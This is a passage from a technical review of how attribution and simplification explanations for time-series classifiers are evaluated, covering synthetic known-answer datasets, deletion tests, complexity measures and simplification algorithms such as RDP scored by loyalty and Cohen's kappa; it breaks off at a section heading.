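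Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), scores time steps and channels separately. It first blanks out each time step and measures how much the whole attribution changes. For the time steps with large changes, it does the same with each channel, then multiplies the two results. On a convolutional network, TSR raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 with the fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving box.

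Ismail and colleagues also ran a deletion test on these datasets. They replaced points with new samples from the process that generated the background, so no single replacement value could distort the result. In most cases, the attribution methods that produced the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall.

The size of the planted region may explain part of this. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not need all the informative values. When the background is plain noise with a standard deviation of 1, a short calculation shows that a single value from the fixed box identifies the class 84% of the time, and the average of four values does so 98% of the time. A classifier could therefore pass the 95% threshold using only four of the more than 875 values in the full-size box. An attribution that marked exactly those four would have perfect precision but a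 recall below 0.5%.

A classifier can also recognise the box while ignoring time. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, generated three datasets of this type with 20 channels and 100 steps. A ridge classifier, a linear model that ignores the order of the measurements, did particularly well on them. Serramazza and colleagues concluded that the datasets are unsuitable for studying time series. Their box also coincided with the segments that their version of SHAP scored, which favours segment-based methods. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) uses the same design for its 60 univariate and 60 multivariate datasets.

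### A label that depends on frequency

In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) object that Ismail and colleagues assume a classifier uses all the planted information and nothing else. They also wanted a task that a classifier could not solve by averaging. Their series have six channels of 500 steps, each with a slow sine wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a faster wave that lasts 100 steps and starts at a random position. The label depends on whether the frequencies of the two fast waves, each between 10 and 50, add up to at least 60. Some of the other channels contain square waves as distractions.

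A classifier that measured only one of the two frequencies would be right about 75% of the time, so much higher accuracy implies that a classifier uses both waves. It may still not use all 100 steps of either wave, because part of a wave can be enough to measure its frequency. The design therefore addresses the objection about averages better than the objection about unused information.

Turbé and colleagues scored attributions with a deletion test that used noise as the replacement, rather than by their overlap with the planted waves. They altered the training series too, replacing up to 80% of the steps in each batch with noise, in blocks of up to seven steps. They compared six attribution methods on three types of network and three datasets: the synthetic data, FordA, and electrocardiograms with and without a conduction fault.

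Shapley value sampling, which averages a point's effect over many random orders of adding points, had the highest or joint highest score in eight of the nine combinations. KernelShap estimates the same quantity differently but scored close to a random ranking. For the transformer on the synthetic data, the scores were 0.943 for Shapley value sampling, 0.362 for KernelShap and 0.407 for a random ranking. Even the better methods ranked points more reliably than they estimated the size of their effects. If a set of points had 10% of the total positive score, corrupting it should have produced 10% of the fall caused by corrupting every positively scored point, but no method achieved this consistently. A point that scores 0.10 probably matters more than one that scores 0.05, but not necessarily twice as much.

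### Class differences on real data

Deletion tests and known-answer tests both usually average their scores over all series, which can hide a large difference between classes. Baer and colleagues checked for this in four large UCR datasets (FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices). They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, applied five attribution methods to 300 test series per class, and replaced up to half of each series. On FordB with InceptionTime, the better attribution methods had clearly positive degradation scores for class 1, but their scores for class 0 clustered around zero.

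To account for this, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average degradation score. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class scores. When the classes are equally large, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class, since (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 is the smaller of a and b. For example, if one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average and the penalty are both 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. Both class scores can therefore be calculated from the published figures. The table shows them for feature occlusion on InceptionTime, with zeros as the replacement. Feature occlusion is an attribution method that replaces parts of the series and records the change in output.

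| Dataset | Average | Worse class (adjusted score) | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In all three datasets, almost the whole average comes from one class, so the number of series in each class can change the result. About 89% of Wafer's test series belong to one class, so an average over the full test set would mostly describe that class.

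Baer and colleagues suggest that networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes. In support, they found that the result depended on the sign of the replacement. When they replaced points with constants between −2 and 2, negative constants generally gave negative adjusted scores on most datasets, while 0.5 often worked best on FordA and FordB. They recommend reporting scores for each class and using several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes.

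The task may be another cause. In FordA, the classifier must decide whether a recording from a car subsystem contains a certain anomaly. It might label a recording "no anomaly" because it finds none anywhere, in which case no small set of points supports the label. A score near zero for that class would then be correct, and no attribution could improve it. Without known answers, the study could not distinguish this possibility from poor attributions or an insensitive test.

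### When the two tests favour different classes

In their later study, which used 150-step series, Baer and colleagues therefore planted the patterns themselves. They made eight two-class datasets, each with 1,000 series for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Both classes in a dataset contained the same type of pattern, either a level shift, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend, placed at random in noise. The class 1 pattern was twice as high as the class 0 pattern in four datasets and twice as long (60 steps instead of 30) in the other four. ResNet and InceptionTime both exceeded 90% accuracy on every dataset, except that InceptionTime reached only 72% on pulses of different heights.

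Baer and colleagues explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion. They used AUC-PR′ to compare each attribution with the pattern's known location, and also computed its degradation score, using zeros and random noise as replacements. Averaged over networks and attribution methods, AUC-PR′ was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. For individual series, the two scores were weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 depending on the dataset and class.

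The averages don't show a difference between the networks. On the six datasets without level shifts, known-answer scores were better for class 1 with both networks. Degradation scores were better for class 0 on all six with ResNet, but on only two with InceptionTime. The next table lists the scores for the four datasets where the networks differed, with class 0 first.

| Dataset | ResNet, AUC-PR′ | ResNet, degradation | InceptionTime, AUC-PR′ | InceptionTime, degradation |
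|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, height differs | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.63 | 0.37 / 0.43 |
| Trend, height differs | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.43 / −0.04 | 0.34 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.41 |
| Pulse, length differs | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.12 / 0.42 |
| Sine, length differs | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.56 / −0.01 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.34 |

The two tests thus conflict mostly for ResNet. For InceptionTime, they agreed on which class was better explained in all four of these datasets. If the conflict came only from how the two scores are defined, it should have appeared equally with both networks, so at least part of it must come from what each network learned.

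### What the classifier may use instead

Baer and colleagues infer from the known-answer scores that attribution methods really work better for some classes than others. This is plausible, because a higher or longer pattern stands out more from the noise. But the inference assumes that the networks use the whole pattern in both classes, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The level shifts are the clearest case. On shifts of different lengths, both networks labelled every test series correctly, but the average AUC-PR′ was only 0.09 for class 0 and 0.01 for class 1. A network can measure the length of a shift from its two edges and ignore most of the points between them. An explanation that marked only the edges would then be faithful, but every unmarked point between them would count as a miss in the known-answer score.

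A network may also identify a class by the absence of a pattern. In these datasets, it could predict class 1 when a series contains a high or long pattern and class 0 otherwise. The small pattern in a class 0 series would then contribute little to the prediction, and a faithful attribution need not highlight it. This would explain why known-answer scores are lower for class 0, even if the attributions are faithful.

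The degradation scores have a related problem. Because both classes contain a pattern, deleting it leaves something close to plain noise, which the networks never saw in training, rather than a series of the other class. If a network labels plain noise "class 1", deleting the pattern from a class 0 series will change the prediction, but deleting it from a class 1 series will not. This could explain ResNet's scores of 0.56 and −0.01 for sine waves of different lengths. Giving each network plain noise and recording the label it predicts would test this explanation. In the datasets with different lengths, Baer and colleagues also replaced 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, so the two classes did not undergo the same test.

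The data may also contain clues to the class outside the planted window. Baer and colleagues normalised every series. A taller pattern increases the series' standard deviation, so normalising shrinks the surrounding noise more. With sine waves of height 1 in class 0 and height 2 in class 1, the noise outside the pattern has a standard deviation of about 0.91 and 0.75 respectively after normalising. A network could separate the classes fairly well from this difference alone. If it did, an attribution that correctly highlighted the background would count as wrong.

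Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, warns that a model can exploit unintended statistical differences between the classes instead of the planted pattern. High accuracy does not rule out such shortcuts, because they can also produce it.

### Answers taken from the classifier

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of ground truth: the part of the data that determines the true label, and the part that influences the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Only the second can show whether an attribution is faithful. They measure this influence by removing one planted part at a time and calculating the change in the classifier's output, f(x) − f(x without the part). They need no replacement value for the removed part because they can generate the same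 synthetic series without it.

This approach uses the classifier's behaviour instead of the designer's assumption, and it exposed significant limitations in the nine explanation methods tested on images, tables and time series. It does not solve redundancy. If a series contains two pulses and either is enough for the label, removing only one changes nothing, so both receive an importance of zero. As in any deletion test, the shortened series also needs to resemble something in the training data.

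*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) rejects comparing explanations with an ideal answer and proposes a score, AXE, that does not need one. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons hide differences between models that make identical predictions. In the heartbeat example at the start, models A and C make identical predictions, but A uses the first peak and C uses the later dip. If the designer had declared the peak to be the right answer, an attribution that correctly located the dip for C would be marked wrong.

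### A package for generating the data

Researchers have usually written their own code for synthetic data, which makes studies hard to compare. Baer created the free Python package xaitimesynth to replace this code. It generates univariate or multivariate series and records the location of each planted pattern. Users choose the background, such as random noise, a random walk or a seasonal curve, and a pattern for each class, such as a peak, a trough or a pulse. They can also add their own generators and save a dataset's definition in a file so that others can reproduce the dataset. The package does not compute attributions or run deletion tests.

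Besides AUC-PR, known-answer scores include relevance mass accuracy, which is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the pattern's window. Relevance rank accuracy measures how many of the top-ranked points fall inside the window, and the pointing game checks only the highest-ranked point. The choice of score matters when a classifier uses only part of a pattern. An attribution that marked just the edges of a level shift could pass the pointing game and have a high relevance mass accuracy, yet do badly on AUC-PR because it missed the middle.

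## Measures of how complex an explanation is

Deletion tests and known-answer tests check whether an attribution marks the right points. An attribution can do well on both and still be hard to read, for example when it gives small scores to 80 of the 96 points in a heartbeat. Researchers therefore also measure complexity, a word they use both for how widely an attribution spreads its scores over the series and for how complicated the curve itself is. The second meaning matters when the explanation is a simplified version of the series. For example, a jagged heartbeat with a single highlighted point has a simple attribution but a complex curve.

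### How widely the scores are spread

The simplest measure is the number of points whose score exceeds a threshold. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of models that process documents, divides this number by the total number of features to make long and short inputs comparable. It also includes "effective complexity", the smallest number of top-ranked features that is enough to influence the model's output. This measure is partly a deletion test because it depends on the model as well as the attribution. If a ranking starts with irrelevant features, more features are needed to influence the output.

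Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the points, and it needs no threshold. Dividing the absolute value of each score by the sum of all the absolute values gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. H is 0 if only one point has a nonzero score, and it reaches its maximum, ln d, if all d points have scores of equal absolute value. For a series of 100 points, the maximum is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. If 20 of those points have equal nonzero scores and the rest score zero, H is ln 20 ≈ 3.00.

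H is 3.00 whether those 20 points form one block or are scattered along the whole series, because the formula doesn't include their positions. A reader would see one highlighted stretch in the first case and 20 separate marks in the second. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports the total variation, Σ |mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ|, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring scores mᵢ. The table gives these measures for five invented attributions over 100 points, each with scores that add up to 1.

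| Attribution | Points above 0 | Points above 0.02 | Entropy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores everywhere | 100 | 0 | 4.61 | 0 |
| 20 equal scores, one block | 20 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 20 equal scores, scattered | 20 | 20 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| A block of 51: one score of 0.50, fifty of 0.01 | 51 | 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| One point | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Total variation distinguishes the block from the scattered points, but it is lowest for the attribution that highlights everything. The count with a threshold of 0.02 has the same fault, because no point in that attribution exceeds the threshold. Entropy rates the uneven block of 51 points as less complex than the even block of 20, which is reasonable if the reader notices only the peak, but not if the software colours all 51 points.

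Entropy also grows slowly with the number of points. Some researchers report it as a percentage of its maximum, and on that scale an attribution confined to a fifth of the series still scores 65% (3.00/4.61). Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, use this percentage because their explanations differ in the number of elements scored. Yet they report 0.992 for one method and 4.91 for another on the same data, so some entries appear to be raw entropies.

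Entropy and total variation can rank methods in opposite orders. Brüsch and colleagues compared seven methods on brain recordings made during sleep, scoring frequencies instead of time points. FreqRISE had the highest entropy, 7.21, close to the maximum of about 7.31 for the 1,501 frequencies in each recording. Its total variation was only 13.96, probably because its scores were almost the same at every frequency. FreqMask had a lower entropy, 5.44, but a higher total variation, 42.29.

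Improving an explanation's entropy can worsen its total variation. Frehr and colleagues set scores to zero wherever the signal had little energy, because they considered scores there hard to interpret and often a reflection of noise. This lowered FreqRISE's entropy but left abrupt edges between the zeros and the remaining scores. In one of the three signal representations they tried, total variation rose more than tenfold on both of their real datasets.

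None of these numbers depends on whether the scores are in the right place. *XTSC-Bench* illustrates this with two attributions for the same synthetic series, and prefers the more complex one because the one with few highlights misses the planted pattern. *XTSC-Bench* also reports higher entropy for counterfactuals and other example-based explanations than for attributions. That comparison is doubtful, because the formula was designed for scores, while a counterfactual is a second curve that a reader can compare with the original.

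### The shape of the curve

A simplification of a series keeps some of its points and joins them with straight lines. One measure of its complexity is the share of points kept. Schwenke and Atzmueller instead report the share removed, which they call data reduction. The formula they print gives the share kept, but their text and results use the share removed. *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues, 2025) counts the segments and compares this with loyalty, the share of simplified series that keep their label.

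Two further measures apply to any curve, simplified or not. The first is the number of trend shifts, or changes of slope. Schwenke and Atzmueller count the instants at which |(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) − (xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₋₂)| is at least r, and set r to 0.001 to ignore very small changes. The second is the complexity estimate CE, which comes from CID, a distance measure by Batista, Wang and Keogh. CE is based on the length the curve would have if it were pulled straight like a string. The formula is CE = √Σ (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁)², where the q's are the normalised values. CE has no parameters to set, but it can only compare series with the same number of points. It only approximates the length because it leaves out the horizontal distance and squares the vertical steps. The squaring also makes one large jump count for more than several small steps of the same total height.

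If we keep only the first value, the peak and the last value of the earlier invented series 4, 4, 5, 7, 9, 5, 4, 2, and join them with straight lines, the series becomes 4, 5.25, 6.5, 7.75, 9, 6.67, 4.33, 2.

| | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Points kept | 8 | 3 |
| Segments | 7 | 2 |
| Trend shifts | 5 | 1 |
| CE | 2.74 | 2.26 |

The number of points falls by 63% and the number of trend shifts by 80%, but CE falls by only 17% because most of it comes from the climb to the peak and the drop after it, which both remain.

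On longer series, trend shifts and CE can disagree about which of two curves is simpler.

| Series of 100 points | Trend shifts | CE |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.34 |
| The same line rounded to three levels | 4 | 1.74 |
| One smooth sine wave | 90 | 0.62 |
| Alternating between two values | 98 | 19.90 |

A sine wave bends a little at almost every point, so it has nearly as many trend shifts as a series that jumps up and down at every step. Counting trend shifts therefore favours curves made of straight lines. CE is low for the sine wave but penalises the jumps in a staircase-shaped series.

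### Entropy of a curve

Three more measures use the idea of entropy but account for the order of the values, which the entropy of an attribution ignores. Approximate entropy estimates how unpredictable a series is. The calculation slides a window of m points along the series and compares every window with every other. Two windows match if all their corresponding values differ by less than r. For each window, C is the share of windows that match it, and φᵐ is the average of ln C over all windows. Repeating the calculation with windows of m + 1 points gives φᵐ⁺¹, and ApEn = φᵐ − φᵐ⁺¹. If all windows that match over m points still match when extended by one point, the next value is predictable and ApEn is close to 0. If only half of them still match, ApEn is about ln 2 = 0.69.

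Each window also counts as a match for itself, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero but makes short series look more regular than they are. Sample entropy leaves out these self-matches and is defined as SampEn = −ln(A/B), where B is the number of matching pairs over m points and A the number over m + 1 points. If 40 pairs match over two points and 20 over three, the result is again 0.69. Sample entropy is undefined if no pairs match.

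Singular-value entropy stacks the windows as rows of a matrix and decomposes it into basic shapes, each with a singular value that indicates how much it contributes. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives shares λᵢ, and the entropy is SvdEn = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ. A high value means that reconstructing the series takes many shapes in similar amounts. The only setting is the window length.

These three measures depend on regularity, so they can give the opposite result to CE. The alternating series in the table has by far the highest CE, but its approximate entropy is almost 0 and its singular-value entropy is exactly 0, because a single up-and-down shape accounts for every window.

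### Removing points without simplifying

Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that removing the intermediate points of a straight line increases the data reduction without making the line any simpler. If 100 points lie on a straight line and a program keeps only the two ends, it removes 98% of the points. Joining the ends gives the same line as before, still with no trend shifts and a CE of 0.34. Conversely, a small data reduction can make a series simpler. In a flat series with one spike, removing the single point at the tip removes all three trend shifts.

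Even so, the share of points removed at first looked like a good stand-in for the other measures. In *Show Me What You're Looking For* (2021), Schwenke and Atzmueller began using attention to choose which points to keep. In a later paper, they tested a few datasets and found that complexity fell as they removed more points. The share removed had an average correlation of −0.95 with four measures: trend shifts, approximate entropy, sample entropy and singular-value entropy.

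Their 2023 study of 37 UCR datasets did not confirm this. They correlated the share removed with the percentage drop in complexity, so a perfect linear relationship would be +1 instead of −1. They calculated the drop relative to both the original series and the symbolic version produced by SAX, which their transformers received as input. The table gives the lowest and highest average correlations for four pairs of attention thresholds.

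| Measure | Fall from the original | Fall from the SAX version |
|---|---|---|
| Trend shifts | 0.18 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| Singular-value entropy | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.05 to 0.42 |
| CE | 0.09 to 0.29 | −0.01 to 0.20 |
| Approximate entropy | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Sample entropy | 0.02 to 0.17 | −0.08 to 0.15 |

The standard deviations lie between 0.29 and 0.56, so the relationship varied greatly between datasets and must often have been absent or reversed. The relationship is strongest for trend shifts, partly because a curve made of straight lines can change slope only where two lines meet. Keeping fewer points therefore leaves fewer places for a trend shift.

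### Why some measures rose

Some simplified series were more complex than the originals. The next table shows the average change in each measure for four settings, each labelled by the average share of points it removed. A plus sign means complexity rose.

| Measure | Compared with | 5% removed | 54% removed | 80% removed | 97% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend shifts | Original | −46% | −72% | −83% | −96% |
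| | SAX version | −3% | −43% | −67% | −92% |
| Sample entropy | Original | −30% | −48% | −39% | −77% |
| | SAX version | +8% | −8% | +11% | −56% |
| Approximate entropy | Original | +18% | −20% | −30% | −71% |
| | SAX version | −1% | −24% | −35% | −72% |
| Singular-value entropy | Original | +41% | +22% | +8% | −18% |
| | SAX version | −1% | −11% | −23% | −42% |
| CE | Original | +31% | +18% | +14% | −2% |
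| | SAX version | 0% | −5% | −12% | −26% |

The 5% column points to SAX as the main cause, since with hardly any points removed, CE was already 31% above the original but no different from the SAX version. SAX replaces a smooth curve with a few levels and sudden jumps between them. Rounding the straight line to three levels had the same effect, raising its CE to five times that of the original line. SAX also turns small fluctuations into flat stretches, which explains why trend shifts fell by almost half before removing points had much effect. Schwenke and Atzmueller likewise suspect that turning the data into symbols raises some of the measures.

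Averaged over all datasets, most measures fall from left to right in the table, which seems to conflict with the weak correlations. One reason may be that each correlation covers a single pair of thresholds, within which the share removed sometimes varied little, and a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. For the pair with the weakest correlations, the average share removed ranged only from 46% to 54% across the ways of combining the attention matrices. For the two pairs with the strongest correlations for trend shifts, it ranged from about 5% to more than 40%.

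Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that the data are the main cause. Some series contain many redundant points, like those on the straight line, and removing them changes nothing. Others are already about as simple as a member of their class can be. Nobody knows the minimum complexity for a given dataset, so a 30% reduction may be most of what is possible on one dataset but only a small part of it on another. They also noticed that classes in the same dataset needed different thresholds, so a common threshold may simplify one class well and add noise to another.

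Percentage changes can also mislead when the starting value is small. With 80% removed, sample entropy was on average 11% higher than in the SAX version, but the standard deviation was 151 percentage points. A few series with sample entropy near zero could produce a standard deviation that large.

### Complexity as people see it

These correlations all compare one computed number with another and involve no readers. Approximate entropy is the exception, because *At a Glance* (Ryan, Mosca and colleagues, 2018) tested a version of it on people looking at line charts. The paper also considered several alternatives and rejected most of them. Ordinary entropy ignores the order of the values, so it is the same for a straight line and for that line's values shuffled. The length of the stretched-out line ignores repetition and can be greater for a regular wave than for random data. Sample entropy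 is sometimes undefined for simple charts.

Ryan and colleagues' version uses the height of the line in pixels at each horizontal position, with windows of two pixels and a tolerance of 20. They chose these settings because the resulting values most closely followed the amount of noise in a set of practice charts. Participants then picked the most or least complex of eight charts, some of which showed real heartbeats, brain recordings or share prices. Ryan and colleagues concluded from these choices that the measure is a reasonable proxy for perceived complexity.

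In another experiment, 47 people saw a noisy chart for half a second and said whether its underlying shape was a rise, a fall, a peak or a trough. They were right almost always at an approximate entropy of 0.2, about 70% of the time at 0.8 and about 50% of the time at 1.2. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Drawing the same data in a taller chart raises the approximate entropy and drawing it in a wider one lowers it, so a value computed from the data alone may not match what a reader sees.

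This is good evidence that noise makes a shape harder to recognise quickly, but recognising a peak is different from understanding why a classifier chose a label. Ryan and colleagues raised the entropy by adding noise, which would also have increased the number of trend shifts, so the result does not single out approximate entropy as the right measure. A simplification made of a few straight lines contains little such noise, so the experiment cannot show whether five segments are easier to understand than ten.

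## Simplified series given back to the same classifier

A heartbeat simplified to a few segments is easy to read, but it misleads the reader if the classifier labels it differently from the original. A tester can check this by running the same classifier on the simplified series. Straight lines fill in the dropped points, so an ECG200 beat reduced to five points still has the 96 values the classifier needs. Marti-Perez and colleagues compared the labels before and after simplification on 28 datasets, using four algorithms to choose which points to keep.

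### Four ways of choosing the points

Ramer-Douglas-Peucker (RDP) starts with a straight line from the first point to the last. It finds the point farthest from the line, keeps that point if the distance exceeds a threshold α, and repeats the procedure on each side of it. In the invented series 4, 4, 5, 7, 9, 5, 4, 2, the farthest point is the 9, at a distance of 5.9. With α = 1, no other point is far enough from the two new lines, so RDP keeps only 4, 9 and 2.

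Visvalingam-Whyatt (VW) starts with all the points and removes them one at a time. Each point forms a triangle with its two neighbours. VW removes the point with the smallest triangle, recalculates the neighbouring triangles, and repeats until the smallest area exceeds α. In the example, it removes the 7 first because the 7 lies on the line from 5 to 9, so its triangle has no area. With α = 10, VW ends with the same three points as RDP.

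Bottom-Up (BU) also starts with all the points, but at each step it merges the two neighbouring stretches of the series that a single line can replace with the least error. It stops when that error exceeds α. BU keeps both ends of every stretch, so the one-step gap between two stretches also counts as a segment, and five stretches make nine segments. Marti-Perez and colleagues blame this way of counting for BU's poor results in their comparison.

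Optimal Simplification (OS) minimises the sum of the squared error and α times the number of segments. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the best solution for a long series from the best solutions for shorter ones. Apart from special treatment of the two ends, OS computes OPT(j) = minᵢ [OPT(i) + err(i, j) + α]. Here OPT(j) is the lowest value of the sum for the series up to point j, and err(i, j) is the squared error of a single line from an earlier point i to j.

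OS can also extend its first and last lines beyond the points that define them. In the example with α = 4, it keeps the second, fifth and seventh points and has a squared error of 5.83, compared with 7.26 for RDP's two segments. However, its running time grows with the cube of the series length, while the other three algorithms scale much better. With OS, a series of 2,700 points, about the longest in the UCR archive, would take some 22,000 times as long as a 96-point heartbeat.

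### Loyalty and chance agreement

Loyalty is the share of simplified series to which the classifier gives the same label as the original. It does not depend on the true labels. If the classifier mistakes a healthy heartbeat for an infarction and makes the same mistake on the simplified version, the simplification is loyal. Loyalty differs from fidelity, which compares two models on the same input.

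When one class is much more common than the other, loyalty can be high by chance. Suppose a classifier assigns class A to 90 of 100 series and class B to the other ten, but assigns class A to all 100 simplified versions. Loyalty is 0.90, although the simplifications have lost whatever distinguished B from A. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the loyalty and pₑ is the agreement expected if the labels before and after simplification were unrelated. Here pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so κ = 0.

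Now suppose that 85 of the 90 A's and five of the ten B's keep their labels, and the other ten series switch. Loyalty is again 0.90. But the classifier now labels 90 simplified series A and ten B, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and κ = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

### Results on 28 datasets

To limit the running time, Marti-Perez and colleagues used only UCR datasets with series shorter than 200 points. They trained a convolutional network on each dataset because they had found these networks more accurate than logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They drew 100 series from each dataset, in proportion to the class sizes, and simplified each series at 100 settings of a complexity parameter. This parameter runs from 0 (few segments) to 1 (many) for all four algorithms.

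For each setting, they calculated the share of points kept, the loyalty, and kappa. The area under the curve of kappa against the share of points kept summarizes all the settings on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the 28 datasets.

| | OS | RDP | VW | BU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 88.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 79.9 |
| Points kept at 80% loyalty | 12% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
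| Points kept at 90% loyalty | 17% | 19% | 19% | 30% |
| Points kept at 95% loyalty | 22% | 26% | 25% | 39% |

Marti-Perez and colleagues conclude that OS and RDP are the best, and recommend RDP for long series because it is faster. RDP's advantage over VW is less clear than the areas suggest, since VW keeps about as few points as RDP at 90% and 95% loyalty. The area includes settings that keep most of the points, where the simplification is almost the original series and would be of little use as an explanation. The number of points kept at a fixed loyalty is therefore more relevant to a reader.

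Those figures use loyalty without correcting for chance agreement. The areas, which correct for it using kappa, are almost the same for datasets with two classes (87.9 with OS) and with more than two (88.6). But at 95% loyalty, OS needs an average of 11 segments for the two-class datasets and 24 for the others. The two-class series are somewhat shorter on average, but part of the difference is probably due to chance agreement, which is more likely with only two labels.

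The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The next table gives the average number of segments at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% loyalty for six of them.

| Dataset | Classes | Length | OS | RDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPointOldVersusYoung | 2 | 150 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| TwoLeadECG | 2 | 82 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 7, 8 |
| ECG200 | 2 | 96 | 3, 6, 10, 12 | 6, 1, 6, 17 |
| CBF | 3 | 128 | 23, 28, 32, 35 | 15, 16, 18, 23 |
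| FacesUCR | 14 | 131 | 35, 37, 41, 61 | 47, 56, 67, 93 |
| Adiac | 37 | 176 | 20, 22, 27, 34 | 24, 62, 100, 138 |

At 95% loyalty, RDP needs only 2 segments for GunPointOldVersusYoung but 138 of a possible 175 for Adiac. OS needs 6 and 34, respectively. Therefore, much of the difference between the datasets comes from the algorithm rather than the data. OS is also worse than RDP on some datasets, such as CBF, because it is optimal only for squared error and segment count, and a simplification can follow the curve more closely but still lose the detail that determined the label.

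With ten segments or fewer, OS reached 90% loyalty on 15 of the 28 datasets and 95% loyalty on 11. These thresholds are approximate, because a loyalty of 95% measured on 100 series has a standard error of about two percentage points.

### Seasonality, stationarity and entropy

Marti-Perez and colleagues looked for data properties that would explain these differences. A stationary series fluctuates around a constant level, while a non-stationary one may drift. They ran a statistical test for stationarity on each series and called a dataset stationary if at least 80% of its series passed, and non-stationary if at most half did. They called a dataset seasonal if most of its series had a correlation above 0.4 with a time-shifted copy of themselves, a cut-off they chose by eye. They averaged approximate entropy over each dataset and counted values up to 0.23 as low and values above 0.27 as high.

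Simplification worked best on data that were seasonal, non-stationary and low in entropy. A non-stationary series often has long slopes that a line can follow, whereas a stationary one keeps turning back towards its mean. A low-entropy series follows a regular course, often with few bends. The effect of seasonality is harder to explain, because each repetition of a cycle should need its own segments. However, a smooth curve that rises and falls only once also correlates with a slightly shifted copy of itself, so the seasonality test may partly measure smoothness.

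Four datasets have all three properties: BME, UMD and two variants of the same GunPoint recordings. On each, the best algorithm reached 95% loyalty with at most 5% of the points. The areas for OS without these four datasets show that they account for much of the overall pattern. The numbers in brackets are dataset counts.

| Property | Average area | Without the four | Opposite property |
|---|---|---|---|
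| Seasonal | 94.3 (6) | 89.9 (2) | 86.4 (22) |
| Non-stationary | 89.3 (22) | 87.7 (18) | 83.7 (4) |
| Low entropy | 91.7 (10) | 88.5 (6) | 86.1 (9, high entropy) |

The two remaining seasonal datasets, Adiac and SwedishLeaf, have an average area of about 84 with RDP, slightly below the non-seasonal average of 85.5. The evidence that seasonality helps is therefore weak, and the study cannot separate its effect from those of the other two properties.

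### Why more segments can lower loyalty

For ECG200, RDP's entry is six segments at 80% loyalty but only one at 85%. If one segment reaches 85%, it also reaches 80%, so six cannot be the smallest number that reaches 80%. Loyalty must have fallen as RDP added segments and then risen again.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a series "infarction" if its mean is below 4, and "normal" otherwise. The original series is 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, which has a mean of 4.56.

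| RDP threshold | Segments | Simplified series | Mean | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | normal |
| 3 | 2 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.22 | infarction |
| 1 | 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.56 | normal |

Four segments reproduce the series exactly. With one segment, the dip disappears. With two, it becomes a wide V that lowers the mean and changes the label. Cartographers use RDP to simplify coastlines and borders, and they know this weakness. Mapshaper, a map-editing program, carries a warning that distance-based simplification tends to form spikes when it removes many points.

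This matters for anyone who chooses a simplification by its loyalty. Marti-Perez and colleagues built a tool in which the user picks an algorithm and a level of loyalty, say 90%. The tool finds the lowest complexity setting that reaches it, then displays simplified prototypes of each class with their labels. A user who asked for 85% on ECG200 with RDP might see every heartbeat as a single straight line. A slightly higher complexity setting could show more of the heartbeat but be less loyal.

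The chosen loyalty level is also only an average. At 90% loyalty, one simplification in ten gets a different label from its original, and a displayed prototype could be one of them. The tool could avoid this by classifying each simplified prototype before displaying it.

### What a preserved label can show

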